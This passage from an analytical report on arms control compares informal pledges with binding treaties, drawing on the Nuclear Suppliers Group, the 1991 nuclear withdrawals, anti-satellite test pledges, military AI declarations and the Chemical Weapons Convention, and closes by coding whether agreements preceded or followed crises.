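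But the rival government can make the same calculation. Both will leave if the weapon proves decisive, which is when the ban would have mattered most. Supporters can answer that the ban survives three times out of four, and that the two governments meanwhile learn enough to write a better rule. Informal agreements also differ less from treaties than they seem to, since most arms control treaties let members withdraw after a few months' notice.

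A promise that is easy to make also reveals little about the government making it. Verdier points out in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that a state shows it is serious by accepting the burdens of negotiation and ratification, but even a state that means to cheat can easily join an informal deal. Informal agreements should therefore work best where others can see whether a state is keeping its word, or where a broken promise would do limited damage.

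### Rules for behaviour

Inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, suggests limiting the most dangerous uses of such technologies but not their development. She sees informal rules as quick and flexible, and also as inexpensive because they do not need elaborate verification.

One of her examples concerns the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack. The United States, Russia and China could promise not to move their satellites within a set distance of one another's high-altitude satellites. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, have proposed 700 kilometres. Another example is a promise not to launch cyber operations against nuclear command systems.

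The satellite rule would be much easier for others to check than the rule on computer networks. Telescopes and radars can follow a satellite, but an intruder in a network tries to stay hidden, and for networks Péczeli relies on the threat of a response in kind. The satellite rule also partly answers the earlier objection that rules on behaviour let states react only after the damage is done, because a spacecraft that crosses the 700-kilometre line breaks the rule before it hits anything.

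Rules of this kind may also suit China, which refuses to discuss limits on its nuclear arsenal but already exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia. However, the United States and its allies have sponsored most of the recent proposals on what counts as responsible behaviour, and other governments may suspect that the rules chiefly protect American interests.

### Two exporters' clubs

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has the longest record of any informal agreement on dual-use technology. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London, and by January 1976 they had agreed on export guidelines. The group grew to fifteen, and the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, three years and nine months after the test. This was no faster than negotiating the Non-Proliferation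 Treaty, although the original seven had agreed to follow the guidelines two years before publication.

The suppliers promised to sell listed nuclear items only to buyers who accepted IAEA inspection of them, guarded them properly and undertook not to use them in an explosive device. They also promised restraint in selling plants that can make material for bombs. They could build on the work of a committee of Non-Proliferation Treaty members, which had been drawing up a list of sensitive items since 1971. But France had refused to join the treaty and stayed out until 1992. It could attend the London meetings because participants were asked to adopt a policy rather than sign a treaty. Its participation mattered because the guidelines would otherwise not have covered a major exporter.

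Nobody inspects the suppliers. Each government licenses its own exports and shares information with the others, while the IAEA checks the goods in the buyer's country. The suppliers still changed their behaviour, though unevenly and under considerable American pressure. France dropped planned sales to South Korea and Pakistan of plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel, but West Germany went ahead with its 1975 deal to supply Brazil with sensitive technology.

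The arrangement was easy to revise, but its members could also leave it alone for years. They held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret nuclear programme. In April 1992 the members adopted a second set of guidelines for such dual-use goods. They also agreed to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, not only of what it had imported. No parliament had to ratify these changes. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the members used the same freedom to exempt India from the broader inspection requirement, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

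The Missile Technology Control Regime applies the same method to delivery systems. The G7 countries announced it in April 1987, after about four years of talks. Members promised to refuse nearly all exports of complete rockets or drones able to carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. They would judge sales of most components case by case. In 1993 they extended the rules to missiles meant for chemical or biological weapons, and membership has since reached 35. China is not a member but has said it follows similar rules.

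The regime has no inspectors either. From 1990, though, American law helped enforce this informal agreement by penalising foreign companies that broke the regime's rules. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile after suppliers withdrew and Washington pressed it to stop. Egypt and Iraq had helped pay for the missile, and European firms had helped build it. North Korea, which had made no commitment under the regime, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

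Lamberth and Scharre cite the missile regime as an informal agreement that succeeded. They conclude that legal status seems to have little effect on whether arms control works, compared with the fear that others will respond in kind. Their examples cannot settle this, because governments may choose informal agreements for problems on which they expect to comply anyway, and those agreements would look successful whatever their form.

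Both clubs also mainly restrict what other countries can obtain, so their members gave up sales rather than weapons of their own. When a rule did constrain a member, the member could easily avoid it. The United States wanted to sell large drones but failed to persuade the other members to relax the limits, so in 2020 it announced that it would apply the looser rules for components to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour.

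### The withdrawals of 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are stronger evidence, because two rivals withdrew weapons they had already deployed. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for battlefields and ships) spread across several of its republics. Negotiators had just spent nine years on a treaty covering long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union would have collapsed before they could finish another negotiation of that length.

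On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with closely matching cuts that also covered nuclear mines.

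Neither announcement provided for verification. By May 1992 Russia had collected the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete, except for some aircraft bombs that stayed in Europe. Outsiders have never been able to confirm how many warheads Russia destroyed. Even so, no treaty had changed nuclear deployments so much in so short a time.

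The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, lists this qualified success among the reasons interest in informal accords later revived. Another reason it reports is the claim that formal talks can delay disarmament, because each side keeps weapons it no longer needs in order to trade them. Bush avoided this delay by giving up the weapons first.

He could do so because the weapons had lost their value. NATO's nuclear artillery had little purpose once Germany was united and Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, and both presidents feared losing control of Soviet warheads more than they feared each other. When rivals still want a weapon, an offer may go unanswered. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile, and then turned down a Russian proposal for a moratorium. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current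 Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury suggests that a moratorium might have prevented Russia from firing an intermediate-range missile at Dnipro in Ukraine that November. This seems optimistic, because Russia could have revoked the moratorium the day before the strike.

### Pledges against anti-satellite tests

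In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station took shelter. The following April the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all states to make the same pledge, and 36 other states had made it by the end of 2023.

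This promise is unusually easy to check because a destructive test leaves debris that several countries can track. It is also narrow, since a state may still build and deploy such missiles, test them without hitting anything, or attack a satellite from another satellite. As the RSIS commentary notes, a government could keep its pledge while secretly preparing to abandon it.

The United States, Russia, China and India are the only countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. According to RSIS, no country opposes the idea in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative. Russia and China gave a different reason, that a ban on tests does not restrict the weapons themselves. They have long promoted their own treaty on weapons in space.

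No state is known to have carried out another destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the Russian one. This is weak evidence that the pledges work, because eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019 with no pledge in place. Péczeli's study of the Washington Naval Conference suggests a more modest use for such promises. Arms control often records what governments have already decided, and she thinks this is worthwhile because it can stigmatise the practice for everyone else. Another Russian test would go against the declared view of 155 governments, which the 2021 test did not.

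### Promises about military AI

In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it pledge, among other things, to review new AI weapons for legality, test them throughout their use, train the people who operate them and make sure humans can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

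Endorsing states meet to compare their practice, but nobody checks it. The American armed forces already had most of these measures in their own rules, so the declaration required little change from the United States, which wrote it. It may have had more effect on governments that had no policy on military AI, though it is hard to name a weapon that anyone redesigned because of it. Péczeli singles out its guideline on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. This was one of the most exact promises in the February text, but the declaration was easy to revise, and Washington dropped the guideline from the version that other governments endorsed from November 2023.

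The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, each of which produced a text for governments to endorse:

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No |

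Russia endorsed none of the summit texts. They became more specific from one summit to the next, as supporters of informal agreements would hope, while the most important military powers dropped out. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea were among those that endorsed the A Coruña text. The US administration had changed since Seoul, and the United States could drop its support without giving notice or repealing anything.

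On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The RSIS commentary calls this a form of moratorium, but it uses the term loosely, because neither country had said it was handing the decision to a machine, so neither had anything to suspend. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to confirm that humans remain in control.

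The Lima statement was still an advance for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse the Seoul text containing a similar commitment. Xi may have found one sentence agreed with an American president easier to accept than a long document that others had drafted. But that sentence is narrower than the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. It covers only the decision itself, so a president who personally decided to use nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI system would still comply.

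### When the first step is the last

Many supporters describe informal agreements as a first step towards a treaty. Critics fear that they will replace one, because they relieve the pressure to go further. Sometimes a treaty does follow, as when Resolution 1884, on weapons in orbit, led to the Outer Space Treaty in a little over three years. The RSIS commentary also credits moratoria on nuclear testing with preparing the way for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although France and China were still testing during the talks.

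Other informal commitments have not led to treaties. Britain, France, Russia and the United States have stopped producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, but there is still no treaty banning its production. No treaty limits tactical nuclear weapons either, 35 years after Bush and Gorbachev announced cuts to them.

Vabulas and Snidal (2011) argue that informal organisations of governments complement formal ones when states are very unsure of one another's intentions or of the facts. They replace formal ones when states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weak enforcement. New technology gives governments both sets of reasons at once, so the theory does not predict which will happen. But it gives some reason to be suspicious when a government praises an informal agreement mainly for its flexibility.

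Officials may have their own reasons to stop at an informal agreement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, doubts that states choose informality simply because it suits the problem, and argues that officials often choose it to protect their own freedom of action. An official who has avoided the legislature this way will not be eager to bring it a treaty later. States can also use informal agreements and treaties against each other. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, find that hard and soft law can work against each other as well as replace or complement each other.

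Critics who say that an informal agreement displaced a treaty, though, have to show that a treaty was within reach. A treaty on bomb material was not, because Pakistan has blocked negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament for years. It would presumably have done so even if the other four had kept producing, so the alternative to a moratorium was no agreement at all.

The objection is stronger for tactical nuclear weapons. A treaty was hardly possible in the autumn of 1991, but it might have been possible a few years later. By then the United States had given up most of its own tactical weapons and had little left to offer in exchange for Russia's remaining ones. A government may still be able to trade weapons it no longer needs for concessions, and it loses that leverage when it withdraws them informally.

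Governments can reduce this risk by writing a call for further steps into the initial text. The 2022 resolution on anti-satellite tests describes the pledge as an initial measure and calls for further ones, which gives other states something to cite if the sponsors lose interest. The Biden–Xi statement has no such clause, and Biden left office nine weeks after making it.

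## The case for binding treaties

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement, each on condition that the others stopped too. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it did. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count more than 200 Soviet and American explosions in 1961 and 1962. In 1963 the same three governments signed and ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since.

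The comparison is not quite fair, because the moratorium also covered underground tests, which the treaty allowed. But the armed forces did want to test in the atmosphere. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only an energetic test programme "in all environments" could keep the country ahead in nuclear weapons. They lost, and no later president has tested above ground.

The strongest case for binding treaties concerns weapons that states still want. States may keep an informal promise about weapons they no longer want, as the United States did after 1991. But supporters argue that when a state still wants a weapon, only a binding treaty can keep its government to the rule once it would prefer to abandon it.

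### What a treaty adds to a promise

A ratified treaty commits later governments, whereas an informal pledge mainly commits the leaders who made it. The US Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had included several senators in the delegation to the signing in Moscow. A later president who wanted atmospheric tests would have had to abandon a treaty that most of the Senate had endorsed. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention under President Clinton, and presidents of both parties kept paying to destroy the country's chemical weapons until 2023. In 2010 Paul Walker, a specialist in chemical disarmament, estimated that this would cost about $40 billion. However, American presidents have left arms control treaties without asking the Senate, which weakens the protection that ratification provides.

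A government that wants to leave a treaty must also give notice. The Partial Test Ban Treaty requires three months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. The Convention on Cluster Munitions requires six months, and a member that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Notice gives other states time to object or prepare, which the two days they had in 1961 did not. But governments may refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Americans insisted on a withdrawal clause in the test ban talks of July 1963 and gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions to get it.

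Treaties normally bind states, so a chemist or a company could break the rules without breaking any law. The Chemical Weapons Convention closes this gap by requiring each member to make the banned activities a crime, including for its citizens abroad. Australia's legislation (Australian Government, 1994) made it an offence to produce listed chemicals without a permit, interfere with monitoring equipment or make false statements. An Australian official told to restart a weapons programme would have to break the law or wait for parliament to change it. Governments can pass such laws to support an informal agreement, as the United States did for missile exports, but the other participants are not obliged to do the same. Criminal laws also do little where no prosecutor would dare to act against the government.

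Some treaties give inspectors a right of access. Without that right, inspectors depend on an invitation, which the host can withdraw when it has something to hide. Walker reports that by late 2010 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out more than 4,000 inspections at 195 weapons-related sites and over 1,100 industrial sites.

### Twelve years to a chemical weapons ban

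The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the subject between themselves in the 1970s, and in 1980 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, negotiations took twelve years from that point.

Iraq's use of gas against Iran made the talks more urgent. In March 1984 a UN report confirmed the attacks, and a month later Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, notes that this draft included mandatory challenge inspections, in which one member can demand an inspection of another's territory. The conference then agreed to start drafting a ban. Iraq had belonged to the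 Geneva Protocol since 1931, so its attacks also exposed a weakness in that treaty, which let members keep stocks of gas.

But the war did not produce agreement on who could inspect what. The Soviet Union opposed mandatory challenge inspections until 1987, and Iraq kept using gas. Its 1988 attacks on the Kurds killed more than 5,000 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination*.

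The end of the Cold War removed much of the remaining resistance to a ban on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, had kept them mainly in case they fought each other in Europe, and they no longer expected to. In 1989 they agreed to exchange data and work out verification, and in 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The United States still wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention. Bush dropped that demand in May 1991, after the Gulf War.

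Negotiators then offered the 39 members of the conference a final text to accept or reject as a whole. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that China and Pakistan had wanted weaker language because they feared intrusive inspections of their chemical industries. Neither blocked the text, which the conference adopted on 3 September 1992 under its consensus rule. Governments began signing in Paris on 13 January 1993.

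### Declarations and challenge inspections

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and industrial sites that handle chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors make routine visits to check these declarations and watch the destruction of weapons around the clock.

Challenge inspections exist because a government that wanted to cheat would leave the incriminating site off its declaration. Any member may request an inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's governing council can block a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours if three quarters of its members agree. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It can then use "managed access", which means covering sensitive equipment,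 logging off computers or letting inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

Managed access is a practical answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn things they were not sent to check. But four and a half days is also long enough to clear a laboratory of evidence. Cooper, who advised the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that negotiators had first imagined challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort. They seem to have remained a last resort, since no member is known to have demanded one, even after the novichok attacks.

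The destruction of declared weapons went much better. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed its last chemical rocket at Blue Grass, Kentucky, on 7 July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline of 2007, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The figure overstates what the treaty achieved against weapons that armies wanted. Russia and the United States owned most of the total and had agreed to destroy the bulk of their stocks before the convention existed. Many of the weapons were corroding and leaking, and most of the systems for launching them were gone. The convention more plausibly changed India's behaviour. In August 1992 India and Pakistan jointly declared that they would never develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons, but the declaration did not provide for inspections or require either country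 to list anything. After ratifying the convention, India declared that it had a stockpile, which it had destroyed by 2009.

Syria is the Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest failure. It joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes, and gave up the chemical weapons it declared. Its forces later attacked towns with sarin and chlorine while it was a member.

### Three inspections or seven

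Insisting on inspections can cost the agreement itself. The negotiators of the 1963 treaty had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree how many times a year foreigners might visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to examine some of the doubtful cases. The offers moved as follows:

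| Date | Western request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 30 over seven years, or about 4 a year | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |

The Soviet figures for 1960 and 1961 come from a Time chronology. The April proposal comes from *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

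The Soviet offer of December 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. Khrushchev took offence, and talks in New York in January 1963 failed. Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the Soviet delegates would discuss only the number of inspections, while the Americans and British wanted to settle how an inspection would work, since better inspections might have allowed fewer of them.

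Burr and Montford find that Kennedy would have considered six or even five inspections a year, which left a gap of only two or three. Both leaders had reasons not to close it. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations, thinks the Senate would never have approved so few inspections after the government had recently asked for twenty. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He wanted to hide the weakness of his forces, which would not have violated any treaty.

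Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither figure came from a technical expert and both were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A rough calculation shows why. The American figure of twenty was based on checking one in five unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 of them a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among those 100 and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty visits would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 31 per cent and three visits 14 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and better seismographs were leaving fewer tremors unidentified. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but the calculation could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

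On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year, which left only a limited ban that outsiders could monitor without entering the Soviet Union. Underground testing then became routine and helped both sides develop new weapons. Robert McNamara had argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a comprehensive treaty than with an imperfectly verified one. If he was right, the demand for near-certain verification made the United States less safe.

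### How many agreements have inspectors

Inspections are rarer than the best-known treaties suggest. In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held a two-day online research sprint in which about 60 professionals and students worked with its database of arms control agreements. One team, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

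- Verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation, where members can raise concerns but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight at all.

The last group was the largest, at nearly 40 per cent. The team counted 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

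These figures are provisional and come from two days' work. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* confirms that the database goes back to 1817, but it gives no totals by level of oversight, and Wan and colleagues do not list the agreements behind theirs. Some of their examples of agreements with independent verification do not fit their definition, such as the American-Soviet missile treaties, under which the two governments checked each other. The zero for the 2000s is also doubtful, because five Central Asian states signed a treaty in 2006 that bans nuclear weapons from their region and requires them to accept IAEA inspections. The database's compilers are preparing their own study of verification since the nineteenth century, which should give a firmer count.

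The drop after the 1990s is probably real, even if the exact numbers are wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute it to lost trust between the major powers. Part of the drop may be because the treaties of the 1990s had already covered the weapons that were easiest to inspect. Agreements without oversight don't always fail. In 1817, the first year in the database, Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. They appointed no inspectors, but each side could see the other's ships, and the agreement is still in force.

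### Signed but not ratified

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has accepted few of the obligations that make treaties stronger than promises. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by another team at the sprint (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues), counted such states. It found that 27 per cent of the states that had signed the Outer Space Treaty had not ratified it. For the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons the figure was 28 per cent, though newer data in the paper's closing note (21 of 95 signatories) reduce it to 22 per cent. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, had the most signatories that had not ratified, at 33, and the note puts the current number at 25.

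The team found no statistically significant link between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether a treaty had two members or many. Treaties with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps, though one might expect states to hesitate most over intrusive inspections.

This is mildly encouraging for supporters of inspections, but the data include only texts that governments had already agreed on. The comprehensive test ban of 1963 is missing because a dispute over inspections stopped it before anyone could sign. Inspection demands may therefore block treaties mainly during negotiations, which a study of ratification cannot detect.

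The team suspects, based on earlier research and individual cases, that domestic politics explains most of the gap. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after Clinton signed it. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly took effect without the United States, which ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force.

### Treaties without a veto

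The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention reached consensus, but later negotiators often could not. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, covers mines, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, and when they reviewed it in 1996, they tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had yet to negotiate. They negotiated it in Oslo in three weeks, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States, which could not block the text, did not join the treaty.

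Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. The Oslo Process began in February 2007, and states adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Wan and colleagues identify four differences between this process and the consensus forum. States had to commit to the goal before negotiating, they set a deadline of about two years, they could vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. A government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise, and governments that reject the goal are not in the talks to obstruct them.

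Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) shows that 108 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions and that 111 were full members in 2025. Wan and colleagues mistakenly give 111 as the number that signed. Some members joined later without having signed. The convention's official website now lists 112 members and 12 signatories that have yet to ratify.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
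|---|---|---|
| Decision rule in the talks | Consensus | Vote allowed |
| Time to an agreed text | 12 years | 15 months |
| Members | 193 | 112 |
| United States, Russia and China | All members | None a member |
| Checks | Declarations and inspections | Members' own reports |

The obvious objection is that the states most likely to use cluster munitions can ignore the treaty. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with people injured in war, lists 18 states that produce the weapons or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia and China. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, cites confirmed use in 2025 and the first half of 2026 by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a member. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Wan and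 colleagues say that, because of the treaty, using cluster munitions damages a state's reputation, but this has evidently not been enough to stop these governments.

Members have kept the rule. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any of them since 2008, and they have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*. Many members probably never wanted the weapon much, as sceptics usually argue, but this was not true of Britain. British forces fired cluster shells in Iraq in 2003, and the defence ministry went into the Dublin talks hoping to keep two types. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave up both during the conference, under pressure from campaigners and other governments. That pressure had much less chance of working on the United States, Russia or China, which had not sent negotiators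 to Dublin.

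## Whether reform came before or after crises

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions followed decades of injuries rather than a single disaster, so both sides in the dispute over timing can cite them as evidence. To make progress, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a crisis.

### A coding rule

A simple rule is to record five dates for each agreement:

- First use: when somebody first used the technology in the way the agreement restricts.
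- First large harm or near miss: the first event of the kind negotiators wanted to prevent that killed at least ten people, at once or by later estimates, or injured citizens of another country. The discovery that existing rules had failed to stop a weapons programme counts as a near miss.
- Start of talks: the first meeting of the body that negotiated the text.
- Adoption: the day negotiators or the UN General Assembly approved the text, or the day of signature if there was no separate vote.
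- Entry into force.

The lag is the time from the first large harm or near miss to the reform's adoption. Harm that accumulates through many small incidents has no starting date, so the table marks it as gradual and gives no lag.

| Agreement | First use | First large harm or near miss | Talks begin | Adopted | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague balloon declaration | 1849 | None | May 1899 | Jul 1899 | Sep 1900 | – |
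| Geneva Protocol on gas | 1914 | Apr 1915, Ypres | May 1925 | Jun 1925 | Feb 1928 | 10 years |
| Antarctic Treaty | None | None | Jun 1958 | Dec 1959 | Jun 1961 | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1945 | Mar 1954, Bikini fallout | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 9 years |
| Outer Space Treaty | None | None | Jul 1966 | Dec 1966 | Oct 1967 | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | Aug 1945, Hiroshima | 1965 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | 23 years |
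| Seabed Treaty | None | None | Mar 1969 | Dec 1970 | May 1972 | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1915 | Oct 1940, plague attacks in China | Jul 1969 | Dec 1971 | Mar 1975 | 31 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | 1974 | May 1974, India's test | 1975 | Jan 1976 | No legal force | 20 months |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | 1942 | Oct 1957, Windscale fire | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | 29 years |
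| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1914 | Apr 1915, Ypres | 1980 | Sep 1992 | Apr 1997 | 77 years |
| Blinding laser protocol | None known | None | 1994 | Oct 1995 | Jul 1998 | – |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 1980s | Mid-1991, Iraq's secret programme | Jul 1996 | May 1997 | State by state | 6 years |
| Landmine ban | 1860s | Gradual | Oct 1996 | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | – |
| Security Council resolution 1540 | 1984 | Mar 1995, Tokyo subway | Late 2003 | Apr 2004 | At once | 9 years |
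| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 1940s | Gradual | Feb 2007 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | – |

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The fire at Britain's Windscale reactor spread fallout that later estimates link to dozens of cancer deaths. Resolution 1540 concerns weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-state groups or individuals. Before it was adopted, a religious group in Oregon used salmonella as a weapon in 1984, and a Japanese cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 13 people.

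By this rule, five agreements came before any large harm of the relevant kind, nine came after it and two followed gradual harm. The list is mostly agreements that people who write about arms control like to discuss, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often reform comes before a crisis in general. The list does show that governments can wait a long time after a weapon's first disaster before reaching an agreement on it. Of the nine agreements that followed a datable harm or near miss, only the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines came within five years of it.

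The Seabed Treaty also belongs to the early group, since it applied the method of the Antarctic and space treaties to the ocean floor. In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. In March 1969 President Nixon hoped that an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to a State Department account reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* reports that the General Assembly approved the text in December 1970 by 104 votes to two.

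The Seabed Treaty required states to give up little. Missile submarines could already hide underwater and keep moving, so a nuclear launcher fixed to the seabed would have added little military value. The Soviet Union had proposed banning all military uses of the seabed, but the United States refused because its navy used listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The final text therefore bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

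### How the answer changes with the definition

The coding rule starts the clock at the first large harm. People who say that an agreement followed a crisis usually have a later event in mind, or a lesser one that the rule does not count. For eight of the agreements, the choice makes a great difference:

| Agreement | Lag from first large harm | Lag from a later or lesser shock |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years | 9 months (Cuban Missile Crisis) |
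| Outer Space Treaty | No such harm | 53 months (Starfish Prime) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | 44 months (China's first nuclear test) |
| Seabed Treaty | No such harm | 59 months (bomb lost off Palomares) |
| Notification convention | 29 years | 5 months (Chernobyl) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 years | 8 years (UN report on Iraq's use of gas) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Gradual | 21 months (war in Lebanon) |
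| Resolution 1540 | 9 years | 31 months (September 2001) or 3 months (A. Q. Khan's confession) |

Under the looser definition, nearly every agreement counts as reactive, even the Seabed Treaty. In January 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs lay in the Mediterranean for about eighty days before the US Navy recovered it. A reader could cite the accident as a near miss that preceded the treaty, although it probably had little to do with it.

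Under a narrower definition of crisis, more reforms would instead count as early. If only a nuclear exchange qualified, both the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be early.

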